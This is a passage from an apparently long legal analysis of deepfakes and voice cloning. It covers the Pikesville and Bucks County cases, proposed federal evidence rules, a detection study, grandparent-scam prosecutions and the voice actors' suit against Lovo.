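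Kathy Albert, the assistant principal whom listeners identified as the "Kathy" on the Pikesville recording, sued Darien, the school system and several of its current and former employees on 1 June 2026. Her case may test how much room is left for such claims. The Banner reports that she alleges defamation, negligent hiring and invasion of privacy, the family of torts that includes false light. Berman described the case as pending, and no later ruling has come to light.

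The clip does not fake Albert's voice or attribute any words to her, and she was not deceived by it. She says that parents and students accused her of being racist, that people called for her resignation, and that the top search results for her name refer to the clip. The defence can answer that being spoken to by a bigot is not discreditable. Her best reply is that the recording cast her as someone a racist boss felt free to talk to, a false impression that fits false light rather well. Under *Piscatelli*, though, she would still have to show that this impression was defamatory.

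### How bad the distress has to be

Intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require a false statement or harm to reputation, so it could in principle cover a fake that everyone knows is fake, but the claim rarely succeeds. Under the test Maryland's highest court set out in *Harris v. Jones* (1977), the conduct must be intentional or reckless, must be extreme and outrageous, and must cause severe emotional distress.

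That case also involved imitating a real person. A supervisor at a car factory repeatedly mimicked a worker's stutter in front of other people. The worker won at trial but lost on appeal because the court found too little evidence that his distress was severe. Ordinary humiliation, even if deliberate and prolonged, may not be enough to win a claim for emotional distress.

Eiswert and Albert could both point to more severe distress than the factory worker could. Eiswert had police outside his house. Albert alleges that she began seeing a therapist and installed security cameras, and that her husband slept with a baseball bat nearby. Distress that severe might satisfy a Maryland court in a claim against whoever made the recording. A claim against a school system would be much harder to win, because slowness to clear someone's name is unlikely to count as outrageous.

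Parents brought such claims before voice cloning was common. The Daily Record (2018) reported that a couple sued in the same Baltimore County court after a student allegedly ran a fake social media account in their daughter's name for more than a year. They pleaded invasion of privacy, negligence and emotional distress, and also named the school board as a defendant.

### What plaintiffs have won

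No American court appears to have issued a contested judgment on a private individual's defamation or false light claim over an AI-made voice or video, though one may exist, since many trial court decisions go unreported. The nearest case involved a celebrity. On 1 December 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the blogger Milagro Cooper liable to the rapper Megan Thee Stallion for defamation, emotional distress and promoting an altered sexual depiction, according to Law360's *Fla. Jury Rules In Favor Of Megan Thee Stallion Over Deepfake* (2025). The case concerned both false claims about the rapper and a deepfake sex video that Cooper had urged her followers to watch.

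The jury awarded $75,000. The ABA Journal reports that $50,000 of this was for the altered sexual depiction, a claim that rests on a recent Florida statute. The judge then reduced the total to $59,000. BET's *Megan Thee Stallion Wins Defamation Verdict Over Deepfake* explains that the court treated Cooper as a media defendant, to whom a plaintiff must send a formal demand before suing for defamation. If the statutory award survived intact, one of the country's best-known musicians won about $9,000 on the older tort claims after an eight-day trial.

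A private plaintiff's prospects may depend more on who used the fake than on the fake itself. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports that a lifestyle content creator, who falls somewhere between a private and a public figure, has sued the underwear company EBY, alleging that it made an AI version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partly nude. She had agreed to be a brand ambassador, so she knows whom to sue, and a company is more likely than an angry colleague to be able to pay damages.

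### Finding the maker, paying for the case and filing in time

Most people in Eiswert's position start out knowing only an anonymous account. They can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order the email provider or platform to identify him, but courts also protect anonymous speech. Under *Independent Newspapers v. Brodie* (2009), a Maryland plaintiff must first try to notify the anonymous speaker and give him time to object. The plaintiff must also quote the exact statements at issue and show a plausible case. The judge then weighs that case against the speaker's right to stay anonymous. Eiswert avoided this process because the police traced Darien. Without a criminal investigation, he would have had to pay lawyers to identify Darien. He could not simply have sued the platforms instead, because federal law largely shields them.

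Some plaintiffs pursue an identifiable person who shared the fake. In a British dispute over a video that Griffin Law describes as a deepfake, nobody identified the maker. Ms Bennett, the woman in the video, instead pursued Mr Yakoob, who had used it against the Labour Party in a local election. He reportedly paid her a substantial sum to settle.

The costs of a lawsuit begin before trial. Banerji points out that the victim would have to hire experts to prove that a recording is fake, which is expensive. Berman notes that Grigoras did that work on the Pikesville clip for free. Few plaintiffs can count on free help. American litigants also normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a plaintiff who wins a modest award against an individual can still lose money.

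Maryland allows one year to sue for defamation, and Eiswert filed nine days before the deadline. The police took three months to find Darien. If they had taken a year, the deadline could have passed before Eiswert knew whom to name, although he could have protected his claim by suing a John Doe in time. Albert filed more than two years after the clip appeared, so her defamation claim looks late unless the court accepts a reason to extend the deadline. The state allows three years for negligence claims and may allow the same for her privacy claim.

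### Are the old torts enough?

Stephen Saltzburg's view that existing law is adequate is more persuasive for civil claims than it was for criminal charges. Prosecutors in the Pikesville case had to rely on a law about disrupting schools, while Eiswert's lawyers could plead defamation, which fitted what had happened to him. Engler's verdict shows that a Maryland jury will award large damages for a false accusation of racism, and the same reasoning applies whether the accusation arrives as an email or a sound file. On this view, legislatures need to make existing claims affordable to pursue rather than define a new wrong.

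The view is mostly right about fakes that people believe. It is weaker for obvious fakes and for bystanders such as Albert, whom the old torts only partly cover. It also understates the importance of enforcement, which decides whether most private people have a remedy at all. The Florida statute helped Megan Thee Stallion beyond any effect on her award, because it also shifts legal costs. Her lawyer said, in a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that Cooper would have to pay the legal bills on the deepfake claim. A rapper can afford to sue without such a rule, but for a teacher with a good claim against a defendant of modest means, it may determine whether any lawyer takes the case.

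## The Pennsylvania cheerleading case: proving that a recording is fake

Few people now dispute that the Pikesville recording is fake. In an earlier case in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the district attorney announced that photos and videos of three teenage cheerleaders were deepfakes, but nobody ever proved it. Raffaella Spone, the woman he accused of making them, had committed a crime, but it did not involve AI.

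### What the police relied on

Raffaella Spone was a private individual whose daughter belonged to a competitive cheerleading gym. According to Chung's (2025) opinion in *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss*, written for the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, Spone anonymously texted pictures of three other girls from the gym to their mothers and coaches. The pictures showed the girls drinking, vaping and apparently nude.

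One of the mothers went to the police in Hilltown Township. She told Officer Matthew Reiss that the pictures were deepfakes, that all three girls were minors, and that her daughter had received messages telling her to kill herself. According to Spone's later lawsuit, whose allegations the appeals court had to accept as true at that stage, Reiss and a detective repeated these claims in a sworn statement to get a search warrant, and again to get charges approved.

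Police seized Spone's phone and other devices in December 2020 and charged her eleven weeks later, on 4 March 2021. Searching those devices for face-swapping software or the original, unaltered pictures was the obvious way to test the mother's claim. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone had found either. Days after the arrest, District Attorney Mathew Weintraub nevertheless repeated all three claims at a press conference, and news outlets around the world covered the story.

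Specialists in synthetic media soon doubted the deepfake claim. One clip showed a girl vaping, and the vapour and her hand passed in front of her face without the smears and flickers that face-swapping software of the time tended to leave. By Spone's preliminary hearing in May 2021, Weintraub knew that the pictures might not be deepfakes. His office continued to press its claims about the girls' ages and the suicide messages, but one girl was not a minor, and Spone had not told anyone to kill herself.

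### A conviction that did not depend on AI

Prosecutors had charged Spone with three counts each of cyber harassment of a child and harassment under Pennsylvania law. Cyber harassment of a child covers repeated, seriously disparaging statements about matters such as a child's body, sexuality or health. The offender must intend to harass, annoy or alarm, and must send the statements electronically to the child or publish them on social media. The harassment provision prosecutors used requires the same intent, but otherwise only repeated anonymous communication.

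On 21 March 2022, the first day of trial, Weintraub dropped the cyber harassment charges. Those charges had problems whether or not the pictures were fake, because Spone had texted adults and one of the girls was too old. Fakery mattered only indirectly, in that a faked nude is easier to describe as a disparaging statement than a genuine video of someone vaping. Spone later argued that her messages were not "seriously disparaging" partly because they weren't deepfakes.

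The harassment charges did not depend on whether the material was fake, since a real photograph can alarm a mother as much as a forged one. Prosecutors had to prove only that Spone sent repeated messages, hid her name and meant to harass, annoy or alarm. She was convicted on those charges and sentenced to probation, which a state appeals court upheld.

Prosecutors can use the same approach when a picture is fake but they can't prove it. But it doesn't cover someone who posts a single fake under their own name, and a conviction doesn't establish whether the picture was real. If the Bucks County pictures were forged, the girls never got a court ruling that they were. Pennsylvania's newer crime of digital forgery would not have changed the result, because prosecutors would still have had to prove the forgery.

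### Suing over a false accusation of forgery

Accusing someone of making nude images of children is much more serious than accusing them of sending spiteful texts. In 2023 Spone sued Reiss, the detective and Weintraub under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their constitutional rights. She alleged they had prosecuted her on fabricated evidence and defamed her in violation of due process. She also sued the township and county over the same alleged violations, and added state-law claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and false light. Two of the mothers and their daughters were also defendants but did not take part in the appeal.

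The trial court dismissed the federal claims because Spone had not alleged enough to support them, and it declined to hear the state claims on their own. It also ruled that she could not revive the fabricated evidence claim while her harassment convictions stood. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a convicted person generally can't seek damages on a theory that would undermine the conviction unless a court has already set it aside.

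On 3 March 2025 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of every claim, but it reversed the *Heck* ruling. Chung reasoned that Spone was challenging only the charges Weintraub had dropped, and that she could win on those without casting doubt on her convictions. The court sent the case back so the trial court could consider letting her amend the fabricated evidence claim. No later ruling has been found. The opinion is non-precedential, so it does not bind other courts.

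The fabricated evidence claim failed because Spone had not alleged facts showing that anyone swore to something they knew was false or had obvious reasons to doubt. An officer who believes a mother when she calls a video fake has not fabricated evidence, even if he should have checked, so it is hard to sue over an honest mistake about a deepfake.

The majority rejected the defamation claim under *Paul v. Davis*, also an obstacle for Eiswert, because Spone had alleged no loss beyond the damage to her reputation. Judge Arianna Freeman would have let the claim proceed because Spone alleged that she had to prepare a trial defence against charges the officials knew did not apply. Freeman also noted that prosecutors do not have absolute immunity for statements at press conferences.

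Neither court decided the state-law claims, which would have faced other obstacles. Pennsylvania allows only one year to sue for defamation, and it gives prosecutors broad immunity for statements they make as part of their job. A neighbour who made the same accusation on Facebook would not have had that immunity.

### How a court decides whether a recording is synthetic

Before a jury sees a recording, the party offering it has to authenticate it. In federal court, Rule 901 requires enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what that party says it is. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this as a low standard. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording authentic, and the jury then decides whether it is.

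A party offering evidence has to authenticate it only as what the party claims it is. A prosecutor who charges someone with faking a recording offers it as the file that circulated, and anyone who received the file can confirm that. If the crime requires a fake, the prosecutor must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the voice is synthetic.

More often, one side offers a recording as genuine and the other side calls it fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never recovered the device that made it. Iowa's Supreme Court held that the jury could see the video because the woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no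 evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

That ruling protects victims whose abusers want to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. But a witness's recognition is weaker evidence when a fake is convincing, because the fake copies the features the witness would recognise. Mitchell, writing on a Berkeley law journal's blog, found few court cases involving alleged deepfakes, and "staggeringly inconsistent results" among them.

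Expert testimony can help show that a recording is fake, but the expert must use reliable methods and may be unable to answer the exact question the case raises. The expert at the Pikesville hearing could not tell whether anyone had used AI, which would be a problem for a charge that requires proof that AI was used.

Device and account records are often more useful, as they were in the Pikesville case, because they can show who made a file and when. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal evidence rules committee, has listed eight kinds of evidence that could support a claim of AI fabrication. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they include odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and evidence that the person offering it used generative AI. Brinsa points out that a person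 could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording itself.

Records can expose a fake only if someone checks them. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

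### How well people and software detect fakes

The rules of evidence leave authenticity to judges and juries. This assumes that people can tell real media from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they can't, according to a forthcoming law article's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested that assumption on the kind of photographs people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and had an AI model write a detailed description of each. Six image generators each produced a fake from every description, 1,200 in all. The researchers showed ten real and ten fake pictures to each of 136 people without forensic training, and gave all 1,400 pictures to four general-purpose AI models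 and three specialised detectors.

| Who judged | Real photos called fake | Fakes missed | Fakes caught from the generator that fooled people most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
| Four general AI models (average) | 0% | 55.9% | 5.9% |
| Best specialised detector | 2.5% or less | 90.8% | 11.0% |

People judged the receipts correctly 64.8% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better than chance against the two best generators. The slowest answers were the least accurate. People also rejected about half of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that thermal paper naturally has. They were more accurate when they said they were certain, getting 82% of those answers right.

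The AI models made the opposite mistake, missing most of the fakes but never calling a real photograph fake. Their confidence was generally higher when they were wrong. Using several models together helped little because their mistakes tended to overlap. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes.

These results suggest that a "fake" label from such a model deserves some weight, but a "real" label deserves little. Even a "fake" label needs caution, because the test included only 200 real photographs, all from public sources that the models may have seen in training. Combining people and models worked better than using either alone, but both were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures.

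The experiment did not include faces or voices, so it doesn't show how a jury would have judged the cheerleading videos. Jurors would also have testimony and other evidence, which the participants lacked. The researchers told participants that some pictures were fake, a warning that someone answering an impersonator's call would not get. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and both generators and detectors have improved since. The closest evidence on voices is still the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which listeners did only a little better than guessing.

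### The proposed federal rules

The federal judiciary has drafted a rule for suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but has not adopted it. Under the draft, a party who says that AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If that party succeeds, whoever offered the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouches for a recording would usually satisfy the current rule but not this higher standard, because the witness may have been fooled.

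The first step is meant to stop parties from challenging a recording merely by pointing out that deepfakes exist, the tactic that failed in *Amyda*. It could also burden someone who really was impersonated. Suppose a man in a custody dispute offers a voicemail in which his former wife seems to threaten him, and she swears that she never left it. Under the draft note, a broad claim of "deepfake" is not enough, but her denial is specific sworn evidence, and a reasonable person might believe it. If the judge wanted more evidence, the woman would need an expert or the man's phone records, which she may not be able to afford or obtain.

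The draft would not have helped Spone. Brinsa reports that it does not apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake, as her prosecutors would have done.

A second proposal, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert. It could matter in a case about a suspected fake if a police officer ran the clip through a detector and simply told the jury the score. The version Furman presented in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. That seems sensible, given how badly the specialised detectors performed for Tan and colleagues.

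Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and revised it after mixed responses. In May 2026 it decided not to publish the new version yet. It has never approved Rule 901(c), although the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that it had worked on the problem at six previous meetings. In May it planned to keep a finished draft of the rule ready in case courts need it.

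The main reason for waiting is that few judges have seen the problem. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That justifies some patience, but a survey of challenges misses fakes that nobody challenged. In the Texas case, the committee learned of the fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

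The committee returned to the subject on 15 October 2026. Brinsa reports that a lawyer from OpenAI told its members she did not expect a scientific method of detecting AI images to exist, and that a Meta product manager said people can't tell the newest synthetic media from the real thing. Both have worked on systems for labelling AI content at its source, the main alternative to detection. But Tan and colleagues note that someone can remove a watermark, one form of label, by having a second program slightly repaint the image. No new rule has followed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

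Even if the judiciary adopted both rules, they would bind only federal courts. Private people are more likely to encounter a fake recording in state court, during a divorce, custody case or harassment complaint. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who says that family cases have become a hotbed for fabricated images.

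## Cloned voices in family emergency calls: fraud and identity theft

In a family emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money right away. Lying to get money this way is fraud whether the voice comes from cloning software or a good mimic, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the voice is synthetic to get a conviction.

### How the calls work

The older version of the scam needs no software. The caller says something like "Grandma, it's me", sounding upset, and waits for her to supply a name. Cloning removes some of the guesswork, but the caller has to find a recording of the right relative and match it to the right phone number. The clone doesn't have to hold up for long, because the supposed grandson soon hands the phone to a "lawyer", whose voice the grandmother has no reason to know.

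Some callers claim a kidnapping instead of an arrest. According to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), a mother in Martinez, California, wired thousands of dollars to people who imitated her daughter's voice and claimed to be holding the daughter. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) describes a similar imitation of a daughter. Both accounts describe the voice as an AI clone, which may well be correct, but a frightened parent can also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's.

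### The Montreal call centres

On 20 February 2025, a federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that ran from the summer of 2021 to June 2024. Prosecutors say the scam took more than $21 million from elderly people in Vermont and over 40 other states (IRS, *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont*, 2025).

In the alleged scheme, callers in and around Montreal worked from spreadsheets of elderly Americans and made their calls appear to come from the United States, according to NPR's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025). One caller posed as a grandchild who needed bail after a car crash. A "closer" then posed as the grandchild's lawyer and warned that a gag order prevented the victim from telling anyone else in the family. Later the same day, a supposed bail bondsman came to the door for the cash. NBC News' *$21M stolen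 from hundreds of U.S. retirees in 'grandparent scam,' prosecutors say* (2025) adds that when a victim lived out of reach, the group allegedly sent a ride-hailing driver or had the victim mail the money to an abandoned house found on a property website.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 973* says the ring "allegedly used" AI voice cloning, but prosecutors don't appear to have alleged that. Their announcement does not mention AI, and neither NPR nor NBC News reports any such allegation in the 14-page indictment. NPR mentions cloning only in a general warning about scams of this kind, which may be how cloning became associated with the case.

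The other public details suggest that the callers were acting, not using cloned voices. Donoghue's *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant* describes court papers about a script that callers had refined over time. Prosecutors also showed the judge a call sheet with the names, addresses, ages, phone numbers and likely incomes of 34 people in Vermont. To clone voices, the callers would also have needed a recording of a grandchild for each target. The scam also began before cheap cloning services were common. Some calls may have used cloned voices, but the case is poor evidence that cloning makes the scam work.

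Canadian police arrested 23 of the 25 defendants on 4 March 2025. They caught the alleged ringleader, Gareth West, in Quebec that July, and Global News reported that he might face extradition. The other fugitive, Jimmy Ylimaki, had gone to Costa Rica and then Nicaragua, apparently after studying Nicaragua's record of refusing American requests. He was still the first of the 25 to appear in a Vermont court, because those arrested in Canada were awaiting extradition. He pleaded not guilty on 24 March 2026, according to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026).

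Lapierre (2026), in *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty*, reported on 28 October that Ylimaki had changed his plea to guilty. No sentence is known, and neither is any conviction of the other 24, so the charges against them remain allegations. A separate indictment accuses seven more Canadians of taking part in the same scam. Police arrested them in May 2026, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026). That announcement doesn't mention voice cloning either.

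### What the FBI counts

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893,346,472, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre. People aged 60 or over accounted for about $352 million of the AI-related losses. This was the first year the report gave figures for AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

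Very little of that money went to callers posing as relatives. Investment scams accounted for $632 million. The FBI's figure for "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a loved one in an emergency, is just over $5 million, and it is not quite clear whether that includes calls made without AI.

All of these figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to report. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Other victims may report AI when none was used, because they have read about voice cloning and assume that a convincing caller used it. The figure for distress scams looks low, because if prosecutors are right about the Montreal group, it alone took about $7 million a year.

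### Wire fraud, element by element

The prosecution must first prove a scheme to get money or property through a false statement. A caller who falsely claims to be in jail and need bail has made such a statement, whether or not the voice is cloned. Under *Neder v. United States* (1999), the falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence a decision to pay. A false claim that a grandchild has been arrested easily meets that test. The jury doesn't have to assess how good the imitation was, although a better one will fool more people, and the victim's gullibility is not a defence.

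The prosecution must also prove intent to defraud, meaning that the caller knew the story was untrue and meant to get money with it. Voice-cloning software on a defendant's laptop would be good evidence of this, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to imitate a stranger's grandson asking for bail money. A script and a list of wealthy pensioners would be similar evidence.

Finally, someone must send a communication by wire across a state or national border to carry out the scheme. A phone call from Quebec to Vermont is enough. None of these elements refers to how the caller produced the voice.

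The main charge in the Montreal case is conspiracy to commit wire fraud. RED FM's *Gareth West, alleged ringleader of $30 million Grandparent Scam, arrested in Quebec* (2025) reports that West faces this charge. Prosecutors must show that each defendant knowingly joined an agreement to defraud, but not that each one spoke to a victim. This suits a group in which one person plays the grandson, another plays the lawyer and a third collects the money. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 40 for the five alleged managers, whom prosecutors also accuse of conspiring to launder money.

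Cloning could still affect the sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines have long recommended more prison time for fraud that uses "sophisticated means", and a prosecutor could argue that a cloned voice qualifies. After conviction, the judge decides whether it does, using a lower standard of proof than the jury applies to guilt.

No American fraud conviction appears to have depended on proof that AI copied a private individual's voice or face, though there may be an unreported case. This isn't surprising, because victims seldom record these calls, and a prosecutor who alleges that a voice was cloned takes on a dispute between experts over something the fraud charge doesn't require proving.

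Courts meanwhile continue to convict people over grandparent scams on the ordinary elements of the offenses, which don't require proof of voice cloning. *Un Canadien est condamné aux États-Unis pour avoir fraudé des personnes âgées* (Noovo Info, 2026) reports a 33-month sentence for a man from New Brunswick. *Dominican national pleads guilty in grandchild impersonation scheme that targeted local parent* (WPXI, 2026) reports a Dominican man's guilty plea.

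### What the copied relative can claim

Like the student in the earlier example, the grandson in such a case has lost no property and can expect little or no restitution.

A grandson whose voice was cloned might have a slightly better chance of being heard at sentencing than of receiving restitution. The federal Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims notice of hearings and a right to speak at sentencing. It defines a victim much as the restitution statute does, but the harm doesn't have to be financial. If his grandmother no longer trusts his calls, he has suffered real harm. The defence could reply that his distress came from learning about the fraud, and that the offence harmed only the person it deceived. A court could accept either argument, and in practice a judge may simply agree to read his letter.

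A grandson whose voice is cloned could in theory sue for defamation, because the caller falsely tells his grandmother that the police have arrested him. But she usually learns the truth within hours, so his damages would be small, and he would have to collect them from someone in a call centre abroad.

Newer state laws may help the person whose voice was cloned. Maryland's identity fraud amendment can treat him as a victim if the impersonation causes him serious distress, and Pennsylvania raises digital forgery to a felony when the forger means to defraud.

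### Whether a voice is a "means of identification"

Identity theft is the federal charge most likely to make the grandson whose voice was cloned a victim in his own right. A prosecutor has to prove that someone knowingly used another person's "means of identification", without lawful authority, in connection with a federal crime or a state felony. Here, the wire fraud is the federal crime. A conviction would also make the grandson eligible for restitution for the time he spends repairing the harm, under a provision Congress added in 2008.

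Whether a cloned voice counts under the identity theft statute is disputed. The term "voice print" may cover only measured biometric records, but the same list includes any "other unique physical representation", which could cover a clone.

A prosecutor would rely on the last phrase. If a mother hears a clone and takes it for her daughter, the clone has identified one particular person. The defence would answer that a clone only has to sound similar to the daughter, and may sound just as much like her sister. It could add that the definition opens with "any name or number", which suggests that Congress was thinking of data. No appeals court appears to have settled the point. The prosecution's reading fits the law's purpose better, but it is too risky for a prosecutor who has an easier argument.

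The name is still the easier argument. A caller who says "It's Daniel" is using Daniel's name, and it shouldn't matter much that Daniel's grandmother supplied it first. Under *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), which concerned aggravated identity theft, the prosecution must also prove the defendant knew that the identification belonged to a real person. A caller who has just heard a grandmother ask for Daniel by name knows this.

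Prosecutors can charge aggravated identity theft alongside wire fraud. A conviction for it adds a mandatory two years in prison, which the defendant must serve after the fraud sentence.

In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the crime of aggravated identity theft. David Dubin's company had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for psychological testing, and had overstated the qualifications of the employee who did it. Prosecutors argued that this was aggravated identity theft because the bill included the patient's real Medicaid number, which Dubin had therefore used in relation to a fraud. On that reading, almost any false bill with a customer's name on it would carry an extra two years in prison.

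The Court ruled for Dubin. It held that the use of the identification must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal, and that in a fraud case the defendant must use the identification itself deceptively. As a rough guide, the deception should concern who was involved, not merely how or when someone provided a service. Dubin had lied about the employee's qualifications, but the bill identified the patient correctly.

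A caller posing as a grandson lies about who is involved, so *Dubin* should be little obstacle in a family emergency case. It also supports Eichner's argument that prosecutors can combine wire fraud with aggravated identity theft. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, complained that the majority's test was too vague to apply reliably. His concern is fair for billing disputes, but impersonating a relative is about as clear a case as the test allows.

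Posing as an invented lawyer is not identity theft, because the lawyer isn't "another person". Donoghue reports that the closers in the Montreal case often used fictitious names. A courier who believed he was picking up documents would not be guilty of identity theft either, because he would not know that anyone was using a real person's name.

The reported charges against the Montreal defendants don't include identity theft, so none of those charges covers the use of a grandchild's identity as a separate wrong. Prosecutors may have thought a conspiracy charge with a 20-year maximum was enough.

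### Robocall law and the Kramer calls

Whether a call violates federal robocall law can depend on the technology used. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act.

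A grandmother who answers a call that uses a clone of her grandson's voice could therefore sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, even if she sent no money. The Act also covers callers abroad who ring people in the United States. But she would have no claim under this provision if the scammer imitated her grandson with his own voice. The grandson would probably have no claim under the Act, because it protects people from unwanted calls and he did not receive one.

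A scammer who speaks live through software that changes his voice into a grandson's could argue that the FCC's ruling doesn't apply because a human was talking the whole time. The FCC's reasoning seems broad enough to include such calls, since it concerns technology that imitates a human voice. But the agency's view carries less weight since *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private suits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act don't have to follow the agency's interpretation.

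The ruling came 18 days after the best-known American robocalls to use a cloned voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to receive a message that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the state's presidential primary. In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a ban on falsifying caller ID in order to cause harm, rather than under the ruling on AI voices. The calls had displayed the number of a former state party chair.

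New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted being behind the calls, and the use of a cloned voice was hardly in dispute, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The defence had argued that Biden was not a candidate in the primary and that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear which argument worked. Neither offence would have helped a private individual whose voice was cloned for a scam call, because both concern elections or candidates.

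### The FTC's impersonation rule

The Federal Trade Commission has had a rule against impersonation since April 2024, but it covers only people who pose as a business or a government body. Violators can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and the agency can ask a court to make them repay consumers. The power to seek repayment matters because the Supreme Court removed the agency's usual means of recovering money for victims in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

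A caller who claims only to be a grandson, as in the first half of a grandparent scam, therefore does not break the rule. A caller in the second half who claims to be from a court or a bail bond company may break it, although the case is harder if the company is invented.

In February 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also sought comment on making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for unlawful impersonation. That could cover a company that sells voice cloning with no real check on consent, and such a company is far easier to find than a caller. The agency appears not to have adopted either change in a final rule, so the gap remained in early December 2026.

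Even with the extension, the money would go to people who paid a scammer. A regulator would have an interest in the grandson's case, but he would gain no right to sue, because only the agency can enforce the rule.

### Callers abroad and couriers nearby

Callers can work from anywhere, but someone usually has to collect the cash in person. The people American police can reach most easily are often the least important members of the group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sixteen Defendants Charged in Connection with Transnational “Grandparent Scam”* describes another such case, in which 11 of the 16 defendants were men from the Dominican Republic.

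Vermont prosecutors had charged nine other people before they announced the case against the 25 Canadians. Seven of the nine were from Florida, New York or California. One of them, a 28-year-old from Florida, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and VTDigger reported in 2025 that he was the latest of roughly half a dozen people sentenced over the scam. A year after the mass arrests in Quebec, none of the defendants held there had appeared in Vermont.

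Trials can also be slow when the defendant lives in the United States. One Miami man faces charges of conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, and of failing to appear in court. He pleaded not guilty in February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Man Charged in Connection with Grandparent Scam and Failure to Appear* (2026).

A courier's best defence is usually ignorance, because prosecutors have to show that he knew he was helping a fraud or deliberately avoided finding out. A man who poses as a bail bondsman and collects envelopes of cash from several frightened pensioners will struggle to claim he didn't know, but a ride-hailing driver who picks up one sealed package probably committed no crime.

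Fast reporting helps some victims more than a prosecution does. The FBI runs a programme that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before the thief can move the money on. In 2025 it used the programme in 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over and froze about half of the $65 million they had lost. Someone who wires money, as the mother in Martinez did, therefore has a chance of getting it back. The Montreal group allegedly took most of its money in cash at the door, so banks had no transfer to freeze.

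## Voice actors against Lovo: who owns the sound of a voice

A company that sells synthetic speech can offer a cloned voice to customers for years, whereas a scammer needs one only for the length of a phone call. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued one such company, Lovo, for copying their voices. On 10 July 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ruled on which of their claims the law recognises.

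Neither actor is a celebrity. Lehrman had worked on television shows such as *Blue Bloods*, and Sage had recorded advertisements and a part in a Marvel video game. They are private individuals, though unusual ones, because they earn a living from their voices, which Lovo allegedly copied.

### How the actors found their voices on sale

Lovo sold subscriptions to software that turns text into speech. According to the actors' complaint, an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, hired Lehrman in May 2020 to record scripts for "research purposes only". He asked the buyer to guarantee that nobody would use the recordings for anything else or rearrange them. The buyer agreed, and Lehrman earned $1,200 for the work. Lovo's lawyers later identified the buyer as a Lovo employee.

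Sage had taken a similar job in October 2019 for $400. Her buyer, allegedly one of Lovo's founders, told her that the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements, would stay inside the company and would "not require rights of any sort".

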